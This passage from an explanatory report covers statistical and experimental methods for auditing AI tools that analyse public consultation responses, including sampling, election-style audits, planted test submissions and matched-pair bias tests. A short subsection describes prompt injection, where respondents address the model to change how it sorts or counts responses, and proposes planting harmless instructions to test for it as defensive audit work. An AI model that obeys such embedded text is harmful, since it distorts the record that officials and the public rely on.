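When two people check the same responses separately, the overlap between their findings can help estimate how many errors both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, marking the fish from one catch and counting how many of them turn up in the next.

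Suppose that the first reviewer finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 12 errors appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 40, or 30%. If she also found 30% of all the errors, and that came to 30, there must be 100 errors in total. The general formula is

total = first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors / errors found by both = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the reviewers found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different errors, which leaves about 42 that neither noticed. The estimate is rough, and a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 65 to 130 for the total. The estimate covers only the responses that the reviewers read. If they read 2,000 out of 50,000, the whole consultation would contain about 2,500 such errors at the same rate.

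The method assumes that the second reviewer is equally likely to notice an error whether or not the first reviewer noticed it. In practice, some errors are easier to see than others. Suppose a sample contains 50 easy errors, which each reviewer notices 60% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which each notices 10% of the time. Each reviewer finds about 40 errors, with 19 in common, so the formula estimates a total of 84 instead of 150. Easy errors account for most of the overlap, which leads the formula to overestimate the share of errors each reviewer found.

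If neither reviewer knows anything about hospices, neither list will include errors like the one that affected the hospice nurse, and the estimate will leave them out. Seeing the same ticks on the screen also leads both reviewers to miss the same errors. The estimate is more reliable if the reviewers have different backgrounds and don't see the model's answer first. But if one looks mainly for legal points and the other for sarcasm, their lists will hardly overlap and the formula will overestimate the total.

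False alarms also push the estimate up, since the second reviewer will rarely repeat the first one's mistake, so the method fails when reviewers disagree about what an error is. In the water trial, the two groups of reviewers changed Consult's themes on about 36% and 31% of responses, and made the same change on about 5%. Treating every change as an error gives 0.36 × 0.31 / 0.05, or 2.2, which would mean more than twice as many responses with errors as there were responses. The method works for plain misreadings that both reviewers would accept as errors once someone pointed them out.

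### Separate samples for small groups

Suppose that 400 of 50,000 responses are in Welsh and the model misreads one in five of them. A random sample of 1,000 will include about eight Welsh responses and has a one in five chance of including none of the 80 misread ones. Even if reviewers find one or two, these will look like stray mistakes. A Welsh speaker who checks a separate sample of 100 Welsh responses will find about 20 that were misread.

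Statisticians call this stratified sampling. The department divides the responses into groups and samples each one separately. It can do the same for attachments, organisations, and responses that a filter excluded as fake. If a group is small enough, reviewers can read all of it.

When the department combines the results, it has to weight each group by its real size. Suppose reviewers find errors in 2% of 1,000 English responses and 20% of 100 Welsh ones. Adding the samples together gives 40 errors in 1,100 responses, or 3.6%. But Welsh responses make up only 0.8% of the consultation, so the true overall rate is about 2.1%. Both this figure and the 20% belong in the report, because the overall rate alone would hide the much higher error rate in Welsh responses.

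The Department for Transport's test for demographic bias shows that a small group gives an imprecise estimate. For people whose main language was not English, about 129 respondents per question, CAT's F1 score was an estimated 0.01 lower than for native speakers. The standard error was 0.02, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.05 lower to 0.03 higher. That range is consistent with the department's conclusion that it found no evidence of bias, but it doesn't rule out a modest bias. These respondents had also all written in English. For the Kharkiv survey, government translators had put the Ukrainian responses into English before CAT received them, so CAT's good score there doesn't show how well it reads Ukrainian or whether the translation lost anything.

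By the rule of three, ruling out an error rate above 1% in one group takes 300 responses with no errors. Checking ten groups separately would take 3,000, or about 16 hours of reading at 19 seconds each. This is feasible for a large consultation, but a department can't do it for every combination of age, language, region and disability, so it has to decide which groups' responses are most likely to be misread, or which groups would be harmed most if they were.

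### Sampling what the model passed over

American lawyers have worked on a similar problem for years. In a lawsuit, a company may have to search millions of emails and hand over the relevant ones. Software does much of the selection, and the other side wants to know what the software missed. In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the documents the software discarded and count how many are relevant. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, an article from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, explains that the test has become popular partly because relevant documents are often very rare. A random sample of the whole collection then contains too few of them to estimate precision and recall.

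A reviewer could sample the responses that the model did not assign to a theme and count how many mention that theme. She could also sample the responses that CAT did not flag as technical and count how many are technical. The existing reviews of Consult and CAT include such responses only in proportion to their number and pool the results across all themes.

However, elusion can be low even when recall is poor. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the share of discarded documents that are relevant. Suppose 100 of 50,000 responses mention a danger, and the model finds 50 of these and discards the remaining 49,950 responses. Elusion is then only 0.1%, although the model has missed half of the people who raised the danger.

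Lawyers have often settled on a sample of about 2,400 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains that 2,399 documents are enough to estimate elusion with 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points, and describes the "odd fixation" on this number that followed. Two percentage points are a lot when the error is rare. In a consultation of 50,000 they amount to 1,000 responses. (The margin is a worst case, and if the sample is completely clean, the rule of three gives a much lower limit of about 63.)

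The margin applies to elusion but not to recall, because only the relevant documents in the sample count towards recall. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) says that software sellers have "grossly exaggerated" how accurately a sample can estimate recall. If a theme occurs in 0.2% of responses, a random sample of 2,400 will contain about five mentions. If the model found four of the five, the estimated recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to over 99%. Estimating recall to within ten percentage points takes roughly 100 mentions, and reviewers would have to read about 50,000 randomly chosen responses to find that many.

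A patent dispute between two fan makers shows what an elusion test can miss. In *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* (2023), Favro was the special master, appointed by the court to settle arguments over evidence. Deal Genius had sampled 2,397 of about 590,000 discarded documents and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. O2COOL then asked it to search the discarded documents for a combination of words that included two people's names. The search found 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. Favro wrote that this raised questions about the reliability of the elusion test, and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of one more search.

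The order was sensible, but the sample was not faulty, because a random sample of that size would miss all 28 documents about 89% of the time. Favro estimated from the two relevant documents that about 530 remained in the discarded pile, which had by then grown to 662,502. Because that estimate rests on only two documents, its 95% range would be roughly 70 to 2,000. The search did better because the opposing lawyers knew what they were looking for. A policy official who knows to look for mentions of hospices could likewise search all 40,000 parking responses for "hospice", "palliative" and "weeks to live" in a few minutes, but would miss a response from a nurse who used none of those words.

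Elusion tests also miss mistakes outside the discarded pile. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* describes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which an elusion test gave a recall of 100%. When an expert reviewed a random sample of all the documents without knowing how the process had classified them, recall was 64%. The software had shown many of the missing documents to human reviewers, who wrongly marked them as irrelevant, so those documents never entered the discarded pile. The article's author has advised plaintiffs who want stricter testing, but he cites two recent cases in which courts rejected a test of the discarded pile alone and required samples of the accepted and rejected documents too.

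A consultation team could follow the courts' approach by sampling three groups of responses for each important theme: those assigned the theme in the final data, those from which a reviewer removed it, and those never assigned it. The second sample would show whether reviewers were removing correct themes.

Testing repeatedly until the result is good also tends to make the result look better than it is. Lewis and colleagues examine a common rule in legal review, under which a team keeps reading until its estimate of recall first reaches a target. A lucky run of documents can push the estimate to the target too early, so true recall is below the target on average. In their simplest example, with a target of 50% and a sample of ten relevant documents, true recall would average about 45%. The bias is small in large samples.

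The problem can be worse when a consultation team redraws its sample after every repair. A mapping with serious errors in 0.3% of responses has a 5% chance of producing a clean sample of 1,000. If the team draws ten such samples without reducing the error rate, the chance of at least one clean sample rises to 40%. Reporting all ten results lets readers see the failed attempts, but a team that reports only the last can present a bad mapping as a good one.

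### Election audits and their limits

Election officials have developed tests that allow repeated looks at the evidence. In a risk-limiting audit, they draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If that evidence doesn't appear, they count every ballot. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full count when the reported winner lost.

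*A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) gives a version with a 10% risk limit that officials can carry out with pencil and paper. Suppose the winner's reported share of the vote is 60%. The auditors start with the number 1, multiply it by 1.18 whenever they draw a ballot for the winner, and multiply it by 0.82 whenever they draw one for somebody else. They stop if the number rises above 9.9 and order a full count if it falls below 0.011. If the winner's share really is 60%, they can expect to read 120 ballots. The expected number rises to 480 for a 55% share and 3,860 for a 52% share.

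The number of ballots cast hardly affects how many an audit must check. Lindeman and Stark calculate that about 97 ballots could have confirmed Barack Obama's win in California in 2008, when 13.7 million people voted. Such a small sample is enough because the audit ignores any error that wouldn't change the winner. A consultation team could do the same by asking whether the model's errors would change a conclusion in the report, such as which of two objections was more common. The audit would look for reversals like one in the Scottish trial, where Consult put theme A ahead of theme B by 41 responses on one question and the reviewers' corrections put B ahead by 79.

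Consultations are easier to audit than elections in one respect, because the database already stores each response next to its themes. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, explain that auditors need far fewer ballots in close contests if they can compare each one with the machine's record of it. But voting machines often shuffle the ballots to protect privacy, so finding the right one can mean searching through a whole box.

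Suppose the model finds one theme in 8,000 of 40,000 responses and another in 6,000, a margin of 5% of all responses. Under Lindeman and Stark's rule for comparisons, reviewers could confirm that the first theme was more common after reading 96 responses, if they found no discrepancies. If 3% of the responses contained an error that helped the leading theme, and no errors helped the other, reviewers would need to read about 600. At 5%, the errors could account for the whole margin, and the audit would continue until reviewers had read all 40,000.

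But Lindeman and Stark assume that each ballot has a correct interpretation and that officials set the rules for reading ballots in advance. Reviewers of a consultation can agree on rules for some cases, such as whether conditional support counts as support, but they can't use a rule to determine what the person who wrote about the bus passes meant.

Unlike an election, a consultation also has no fixed rule for turning responses into a result. The engineer's warning might change the policy even if it is the least common point raised. An audit could confirm that the summary ranks the ten most common themes correctly and still leave the minister unaware of the warning. If the outcome depends on one response, the margin is one in 50,000, and the auditors have to read nearly all the responses.

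The need for a full recount is another obstacle, because the risk limit holds only if officials will count every ballot when the evidence is weak. At the Department for Transport's rate for careful manual analysis, about 4.5 minutes per response, recoding 50,000 responses would take 3,750 hours. A department that isn't prepared to do this can still use the method to decide how much to read, but it can't claim that the risk of a wrong conclusion is below 10%. *Bayesian Election Audits in One Page* (Malagon and Rivest, 2018) describes an alternative that limits the average risk of a wrong outcome rather than the worst-case risk. It may be less demanding, but it also needs ballots that people can read in an agreed way.

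Consultation teams could immediately copy the manifest used in election audits, a list of how many ballots each box contains. Auditors can't rely on the voting machine alone for these counts. Fuller and colleagues warn that errors in the manifest about as large as the winner's margin can invalidate the audit. Lindeman and Stark write that without good evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots, an audit "might be mere theater". For a consultation, the manifest would list the number of submissions that arrived, the number that staff excluded as fake or merged as duplicates, and the number of attachments that yielded no text. If 2% of the submissions are unaccounted for, reviewers can't confirm the order of two themes that are 1% apart, however many of the remaining responses they read.

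## Tests with planted submissions and matched pairs

An auditor who samples real responses may have to read tens of thousands of them to find a rare error. It is often quicker to create test cases with known right answers. She can write a response that makes an unusual point, add it to the data and see whether the point reaches the final report. She can also enter the same response in two versions, for example in standard English and in dialect, and see whether the software treats them alike.

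### Following a planted point through the process

Suppose the ministry in the parking-permit example wants to know how well its process handles rare points. An auditor writes 50 responses, each making a different point that matters to the policy and that few real respondents are likely to make. In one, a care-home manager explains that she renews permits for residents who have lost the capacity to consent, and that the new website won't accept her signature. The auditor records which responses are planted, mixes them with the 40,000 real ones and checks after each step how many of the 50 points remain.

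| Step | What the auditor checks | Points left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 50 |
| Intake | The text is readable and no filter has removed it | 48 |
| Theme generation | The list of themes contains the point in recognisable form | 39 |
| Theme mapping | The model has assigned the response to that theme | 36 |
| Written summary | Someone who reads only the report would learn of the point | 35 |

In this example 35 of the 50 points survive, or 70%. The usual formula gives the 95% confidence interval:

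0.7 ± 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) = 0.7 ± 0.13

So about 57% to 83% of such points would survive. Planting 200 points would halve the margin of error, but the ministry can already see that theme generation needs repair, because nine of the 15 losses happened there.

The survival rate also gives a rough estimate of how many rare points the report is missing. If the report contains 28 genuine rare points and 70% survive, respondents probably made about 40, and 12 are missing. Given the confidence interval, the number missing could be from about 6 to 21. This assumes that the planted points are as hard to catch as the real ones.

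The 50 planted responses should each make a different point. If they all mentioned the care home, that point would either make the list of themes or not, and most of the responses would have the same outcome. The interval would then be calculated from 50 results when there was nearly only one. The auditor should also run the process once without the planted responses, in case a theme would have been on the list anyway.

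She can run the test on a copy of the data, which leaves the real counts untouched, but the officials who edit the themes and write the report would have extra work and would know it was an exercise. Hiding the planted responses in the live data tests these officials under normal conditions, but someone must remove every one before the report is final. The copy is the better default, since a made-up warning that reached a minister's briefing would do more harm than the test is worth.

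The same method can measure how many errors reviewers notice. If an auditor deliberately assigns the wrong themes to 100 responses and mixes them into a batch of 1,000, and reviewers correct 60 of the 100, then the reviewers notice about 60% of errors of that kind. Neither the CAT evaluation nor the Pathways to Work evaluation reports using this method to test the software or the reviewers.

Planted responses can also test for subtle errors. The auditor could write 50 versions of "fine by me, so long as there's still a person on the phone" and count how often the process keeps the condition. She could also plant ambiguous remarks, like the one about the bus passes. She knows what she meant by them, but nobody could tell from the text, so the correct result is "unclear", and she would check whether the process ever produces it.

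### Synthetic responses and the MIMDE study

A language model could write hundreds of planted responses in minutes. *MIMDE* (Francis, Esnaashari and colleagues, 2024) tested how well such synthetic responses substitute for human ones. The name stands for multi-insight multi-document extraction, which means finding the points made in a set of texts and identifying which texts make each one.

The researchers paid more than 1,000 people to answer five invented consultation questions, such as whether a ban on pavement parking would help accessibility. Three other people labelled each response, and a theme counted if two of them agreed on it. The researchers also had GPT-4 and three other models write a synthetic set of responses. They gave the models one to three points to include in each response, a personality to adopt, and some real responses as examples. The human set cost £7,772 and the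 synthetic set cost £443.

Twenty models then drew up themes for both sets and mapped them back to the responses.

| | Human responses | Synthetic responses | Correlation between the two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reference themes found | 46% to 80% | 68% to 93% | 0.71 |
| Best F1 score for mapping | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.001 |

Theme generation was easier on the synthetic responses, probably because models express a point in more uniform ways than people do. Models that did well on the synthetic responses also tended to do well on the real ones. Synthetic data can therefore help a department choose between models for this step, although the models will find fewer themes in real responses.

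For mapping, the synthetic scores had almost no relation to the human ones. Scores were low on both sets partly because each model mapped the themes it had found itself, so any theme it had missed was also missing from the mapping. Francis and colleagues suggest two reasons why the synthetic responses scored even lower. These responses contained more points each, and the models that wrote them may have left out some points or expressed them too vaguely to detect, which would make some of the "known" answers wrong.

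The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and later results are mostly better. In a blind test in 2025, CAT found 75% of the human themes and scored 0.75 for mapping. That score isn't comparable with 0.45, because CAT was mapping themes that people had written. The Department for Transport also cites DECOTA, a tool by Player and colleagues that captured 80% to 100% of human themes in four surveys, counting partial overlaps.

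Progress in theme generation may be smaller than these figures suggest. The Turing Institute collected answers to five of CAT's blind questions in the same way and in about the same numbers as for MIMDE, so the answers may well be the same data. CAT found about 80% of the human themes on those questions, which is better than GPT-4's 64% in MIMDE but no better than the best of the 20 older models.

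Two people who don't know the intended point should read each planted response and write down what it says, and the auditor should discard any response they read differently. For 50 short responses, this takes each reader about an hour. A person should decide whether each point survived. The best automatic judge in MIMDE, GPT-4, reached an F1 score of only 0.81 against human judgement, and MIMDE recommends matching by hand when the result matters. A high survival rate among model-written responses is weak evidence, because they are the easy cases at theme generation.

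A model is also likely to choose the wrong points. *DOCKET* (2026) links 42.3 million comments on American regulations to the proposed and final rules. When its researchers asked models how a rule should change, the models wrote realistic comments, but these mostly repeated claims by government bodies and industry and rarely included the points that trade unions, advocates or individuals had made. Telling a model to adopt a persona didn't help. Planted responses like these would leave out many of the points the auditor most needs to test, and a hospice nurse or a wheelchair user could probably write better ones in an afternoon.

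### Text addressed to the software

Some respondents may address the model instead of the officials to try to change how it sorts or counts responses, which is known as prompt injection. The Department for Transport lists exercises against malicious survey responses among its ongoing safety work on CAT, but its evaluation reports no results from them.

An auditor can plant a few responses containing harmless instructions to the model that would leave a visible trace if it followed them. She should check whether the model still records the ordinary points in those responses. She should also compare its results for the other responses in the batch with those from a run without the planted text. Both British tools batch responses during theme generation, so one person's text could affect how the model interprets other people's.

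A filter that deletes every response of this kind could wrongly discard sincere ones. Someone who writes "if a computer is reading this, please pass it to a human" may also make a good point about parking. The process should flag that sentence for a person to read and keep the rest of the response.

### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two versions of one text that differ in a single respect, such as the writer's gender. A consistent difference between their results must therefore come from that change.

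*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used this method on real public-sector records. The records were short descriptions of older people's care needs, written by social workers at a London council. Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, made a second version of each with the person's gender reversed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Four models summarised both versions at six length settings. The 617 pairs produced 29,616 summaries.

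Much of the work went into making the pairs equivalent. Rickman removed texts that would describe a different situation after the swap, such as those about domestic violence or a mastectomy. He used Meta's Llama 3 model to correct the spelling and swap the gender, then discarded any pair whose sentences no longer matched in number and length. He also tested the three programs he planned to use to score the tone of the summaries. One gave different scores to the original texts depending on the person's gender, so he dropped it to avoid mistaking its bias for bias in the summaries.

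Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences between men and women, but Google's Gemma's did. For men, Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health. It described a case as "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women, and 18 of its 19 uses of "disabled" were about men. In one pair, it wrote that the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" and that the woman had "subsequent health complications".

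A reviewer who checked the woman's summary against her record would probably have passed it, since those illnesses are health complications. The problem is visible only when her summary is compared with the man's, and the evidence is convincing only when the difference recurs over hundreds of pairs. Matched pairs are therefore one of the few ways to find subtle errors that follow a pattern. Rickman also searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which any model had invented a diagnosis, so the difference came mostly from Gemma leaving out women's conditions rather than inventing conditions for men.

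Rickman did not test whether care managers would act differently on the two summaries. Both newer models were small and dated from 2024, and Llama 3 had an odd advantage because it was summarising text it had tidied up itself. The results are weak evidence about the models governments use now, but the method would work just as well on them.

In a consultation, an auditor could pair "I know it's cheaper, but my eyesight's failing and I can't read a screen" with "A ken it's cheaper, but ma eyes are done an A cannae read a screen." Such pairs are worth testing because a model can detect who is writing from very few cues. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, found that signs of race, gender and age in people's writing consistently influenced models' answers on subjects including medicine and government benefits. They studied answers to users,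 not summaries, but their result weakens one of CAT's safeguards. CAT keeps demographic details out of the instructions to the model, but the model still sees the dialect in the response.

Dialect and length are harder to vary than gender. Speakers of the dialect should write the dialect version, and separate readers should confirm that both versions make the same points. To vary length, the auditor can add a few sentences of pleasantries. She can also change a respondent's stated job, but only where the job is irrelevant. If an engineer and a florist both warn that a safety clause will fail, a summary may reasonably mention that one of them is an engineer.

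Suppose the auditor runs 200 dialect pairs and the model treats both versions alike in 181. In 15 pairs it finds the theme only in the standard version, and in four only in the dialect version. If dialect made no difference, the 19 disagreements would split at least this unevenly only about 2% of the time. So dialect probably does have an effect, and the model misses the theme in about 11 more of every 200 dialect versions than standard ones.

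Written summaries are harder to compare than themes, because a model can produce two different summaries of the same text. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) ran each prompt twice for this reason. It also masked the demographic words in the summaries before comparing them, so that the comparison depended only on the model's choice of content and wording.

### Comparisons between groups of respondents

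Evaluators can also compare a model's accuracy on real responses from different groups. This takes less work than writing matched pairs, but the groups may differ in what they say as well as who they are. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) reports that models, particularly Claude models, covered European Parliament speeches from left-of-centre parties more completely than those from other parties. The cause might be the parties' politics, or those speeches might have been easier to summarise. Swapping the party labels on the same speeches would help distinguish between these explanations.

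For Pathways to Work, the Incubator for AI compared answers by whether the respondent reported a disability or health condition.

| Disability or health condition | F1 score (95% interval) | Share marked "None of the above" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.819 (0.815 to 0.822) | 4.41% |
| No | 0.815 (0.806 to 0.822) | 4.39% |
| Preferred not to say | 0.808 (0.796 to 0.819) | 5.80% |

The F1 scores are almost the same, but they come from reviewers who had already seen Consult's themes. The comparison also puts everyone with a disability into one group. A person with a learning disability may write very differently from a person with back pain, so an average over both could hide a problem that affects only one of them.

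The last column shows how often an answer made a point that was missing from the list of themes. The rate was about a third higher for people who preferred not to say whether they were disabled. The Incubator for AI considers this difference too small to matter because Cramér's V, a standard measure of effect size, was only 0.02, and researchers conventionally call anything below 0.1 negligible. But Cramér's V stays low when an outcome is rare and one of the groups is small, as here. Reading a hundred of those answers would better show whether the list had left out a point these respondents shared.

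In the Department for Transport's blind test of CAT for demographic bias across three questions, respondents' characteristics together explained almost none of the variation in accuracy. The only statistically significant differences were that CAT's F1 scores were about 0.03 higher for Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents than for white respondents. With some 15 comparisons, about one would look significant by chance, and these two differences did not recur consistently when the department analysed each question separately.

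According to the evaluation, the team assessed whether CAT was systematically less accurate for specific groups and found no evidence that it was. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* mistakenly states that it was.

The department acknowledges limits to its test. Only seven participants had no formal qualifications, and the test covered theme mapping but not theme generation. The human coders and the model might also have misread the same people, in which case CAT would have scored well by making the same mistakes as the coders. Matched pairs avoid this problem because they compare the model with itself.

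Even when groups have equal average scores, a model's errors on individual themes can differ between them. The Department for Transport cites a 2025 study by Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, who found that models' errors in coding interviews were related to the interviewee's characteristics. The pattern was not consistent across groups, themes and models, which makes the errors harder to correct. A model might assign "cost" too often and "safety" too rarely to older people's responses, and their average F1 score could still match everyone else's. Evaluators should therefore compare groups on each important theme, and plant extra responses where a group is too small to compare.

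A government's security approval doesn't replace such tests. *When “Government-Approved” LLMs Silence Citizen Voices* reports that at least ten American agencies analyse public comments with models authorised under FedRAMP, the federal security programme for online services. FedRAMP doesn't evaluate whether a model treats groups fairly.

### Repeating the tests after a change

Test results apply only to the model, instructions and kind of question tested. Gemma and Llama 3 were similar in size and came out in the same year, yet only one of them described men and women differently. So a department that replaces its model should rerun all its tests. Even if the new model is better on average, it may leave out points that the old one included.

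A new topic is also a reason to retest, because a planted response about parking permits shows little about how the model will process responses on fisheries. On Pathways to Work, Consult's first scores on the campaign website's questions were below 0.5, even though those questions concerned the same benefit reforms as the main consultation.

Some of the variation is random. The Department for Transport averaged CAT's blind theme-generation results over five runs because the output changes each time. If a planted point appears in three out of five runs, a real point like it has roughly a 60% chance of appearing in the one run that is actually used.

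Repeating a test is cheap once the planted responses are written. To test mapping, the auditor needs to run only those responses. To test theme generation, the auditor must run them with the full data, because a point is rare only relative to the other responses, but even a full run costs a few hundred pounds. Writing 50 new responses at 15 minutes each takes about 12 hours.

Some of the planted responses have to be new each time. Engineers who keep adjusting the instructions until the summary includes the same 50 points may end up with a system that reliably includes only those 50. The department acknowledges a similar risk for CAT, whose developers repeatedly used the same data to improve and evaluate it. An auditor can prevent this by keeping half of her planted responses secret from the engineers.

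### Errors that nobody thinks to plant

An auditor can only plant submissions to test for errors she has thought of. If she doesn't know that many hospice patients die within six weeks of applying for a permit, she won't write a response about it, and finding that 95% of her other points appear in the summary is little evidence that this one would. Her points will also tend to resemble those officials already have in mind, which the process probably handles best.

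Matched pairs have a different limitation, which is that they detect only unequal treatment. If the model drops the condition about the telephone service from both versions of a response, the versions match and the pair passes. A model that misreads everybody in the same way will therefore pass the test.

Asking other people to write the responses helps with the first problem. Hospices, disability groups and parking officers would each think of points an auditor would miss, and they needn't see the software or the data. A department can also look back at policies that went wrong, find the warning someone sent in at the time, and plant a new version of it in the next consultation.

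## Using several models to find disputed readings

An auditor knows what a planted submission means because she wrote it, but many real comments support several reasonable readings. An accuracy score doesn't show this because it compares the model's answer with the one reading a person chose. Suppose a shopkeeper writes that a new stocking rule will make her throw away fruit and lose money. If the human coder chose "cost to small shops" and the model chose "food waste", the model scores zero, although both labels are right. An auditor can find such comments by running several models on the same text and seeing where their answers differ.

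### Four models and 1,260 comments

Najera and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium on the comments about which foods American shops must stock to accept SNAP benefits. Each model processed every comment five times, with the instructions worded differently each time. It had to record whether the writer supported the rule and name the main argument in one or two words.

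The researchers labelled 150 comments themselves to check the results. The models' average accuracy in identifying support or opposition was between 93% and 96%, so an ordinary evaluation would have shown little difference between them. But GPT-5.4 and Gemini divided the comments into about 235 themes per run, while Mistral used only 137. For each comment, the researchers then compared the themes that the four models assigned most often.

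| Result for a comment | Models' own themes | Expert list of themes |
|---|---|---|
| All four models chose the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| The models chose two different themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| The models chose three or four different themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| The models disagreed about support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The 1.4% is only 18 comments, and it overstates the disagreement. In one example that the researchers classed as a deep disagreement, the models' labels included "Access", "Food Access" and "Reduced Access", which an official would probably merge. The models also had to pick a single main argument, so two models that both detected waste and cost could still give different answers, whereas Consult and CAT can assign both themes.

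The expert list, 17 arguments that nutrition researchers drew up in 2018 from a sample of the same comments, removes the differences in wording. With this list, the models' answers still differed on 70% of comments. Their accuracy on themes ranged from 41% for Mistral to 70% for Gemini, while their accuracy on support or opposition stayed between 91% and 93%. A department that tested only accuracy on support or opposition could therefore choose a model whose themes mostly don't match those of its own staff.

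Some of the remaining disagreement probably comes from the list, which has separate entries for "Food access" and "Access to Healthy Food", and for "Nutrition" and "Health". Form letters also distort the percentages. Of the 1,260 comments, 475 were near-copies of nine campaign letters, so how the models treated those nine letters determined more than a third of the result.

Najera and colleagues argue that the expert list suppresses disagreement without resolving it. This is true when a comment makes a point that isn't on the list and all four models choose the same nearest entry. But a list also removes trivial differences between labels, such as "Access" and "Food Access". Neither percentage shows how many comments have one clear reading. A department would learn more by comparing the four models' totals for each theme, which would show whether the choice of model changes its report.

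### Forty comments and one human reader

The researchers next drew 40 comments, ten from each row of the table under the expert list. The four models and one person labelled them independently. All five then saw the models' labels and could revise their own.

In one comment, a convenience store worker opposed the rule, writing that the shop already stocked more fresh food as customers asked for it and that it also served people who don't use SNAP. The worker said perishable food would spoil if the shop had to display a minimum number of units of every product at all times.

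| Reader | First label | After seeing the other labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | small store burden | Kept |
| Gemini | Inventory waste | Kept |
| Llama | Small Business Impact | Practicality Concerns |
| Mistral | small business impact | inventory requirements |
| Human | Rules will restrict convenience stores' ability to operate | Unworkable requirements for convenience stores |

All these labels are defensible, but they would lead an agency to different responses. If the problem is waste, the agency could lower the minimum for perishable food. The label "small business impact" doesn't suggest any particular change. An official who saw only the first labels would learn about the spoiled food from Gemini's label alone.

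The person changed 21 of the 40 labels after seeing the models' answers. Twelve of the new labels matched one that a model had proposed, and nine matched none. GPT-5.4 and Gemini each changed nine labels, and Llama and Mistral each changed 17. Seeing several competing labels may prompt a reviewer to reconsider when a single ticked box would not. But the study didn't measure whether the revised labels were better, and the models' answers may simply have anchored the person.

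The nine new human labels are also weaker evidence of human insight than they seem, because the models had to answer in one or two words but the person could write a phrase. The counts depend on which labels the researchers treated as equivalent. They merged by hand the software's 52 groups of similar labels into 34. Llama's share of new labels was 50% with the software's groups and 30% in the main results.

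Najera and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one technical, repetitive rule, that a single person labelled the 40 comments, and that their 150 reference labels represent one reading. Suppliers also update their models, so the results may not last. Because they deliberately included many disputed comments among the 40, the rates of revision don't apply to the whole consultation.

### Majority votes and disagreement maps

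The Department for Transport found that a majority vote among models improved CAT's theme mapping, especially the ranking of themes. Voting helps when each model is usually right. If three models each detect a theme 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, at least two of them will detect it about 97% of the time.

But voting makes difficult points harder to find. If each of the three models has a 30% chance of recognising the hospice nurse's warning, there is a 66% chance that at least one will recognise it, but only a 22% chance that at least two will. CAT looks for rare themes separately, which may keep the nurse's point but doesn't help with an unusual reading of a common theme.

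A majority vote also hides disagreement about what the writer wants. For one SNAP comment, Gemini recorded opposition and the other three models recorded support. A vote would count the writer as a supporter, and the total would not show that the models disagreed.

Sometimes the model in the minority is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote missed many of those correct answers because the other models tended to get the same questions wrong.

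Disagreement mapping keeps every model's reading and sends the disputed comments to people. It works only if models disagree about the same texts as people do, and there is good evidence that they do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares 13 models with human coders. In the studies where human coding was more consistent, the models' agreement with another human coder was about 0.89 on texts where two people had agreed, and 0.66 where those two had disagreed. The models also disagreed with one another much more on the texts that people disagreed about.

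Reading every disputed comment can take a long time. If the models disagreed on the 40,000 parking responses as often as they did on the SNAP comments under the expert list, people would have to read about 28,000 responses. At one minute each, that would take 467 hours. A department could read only the responses where the models disagree about support or choose three or more themes. That would leave about 8,400 responses, or 141 hours of reading.

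It could also read a few hundred disputed responses and use them to improve the theme definitions. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes such a procedure, in which an expert answers questions about real passages that models disagree on, and a model then rewrites the definition. The model is instructed to take every rule from the expert's answers and to leave open whatever the expert did not settle. This is a sensible safeguard, because the model could otherwise make the policy choice itself.

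If the models disagree about an ambiguous remark, such as the one about the bus passes, the database can keep both readings. If the total number of supporters varies from 5,000 to 7,000 depending on the model, the report should also give that range, which CAT's confidence interval would not show.

Mapping can't find a reading that none of the models produces. For one letter from rural Wisconsin, all four models' final labels were about access to food, while the human reader's label was that the rule would accelerate food insecurity. If all the models label the remark about the bus passes as praise, that remark will also look like a clear case.

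### Models as judges

Officials can also ask a judge model to check a written summary against the submissions. The model either rates the summary or answers a narrower question, such as whether the summary mentions the hospice nurse's warning. The narrower question is better for an audit because a person can check the answer quickly.

Evaluators validate a judge model by comparing its answers with people's answers to the same questions on a sample of cases. The judge that decided whether CAT's themes matched human ones reached a macro F1 score of 0.8 against human labels. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "same" and "different", which matters because most pairs of themes don't match. If CAT produces 12 themes and people produce ten, there are 120 pairs and perhaps ten matches. A judge that always answered "different" would be right 92% of the time, but its macro F1 would be 0.48.

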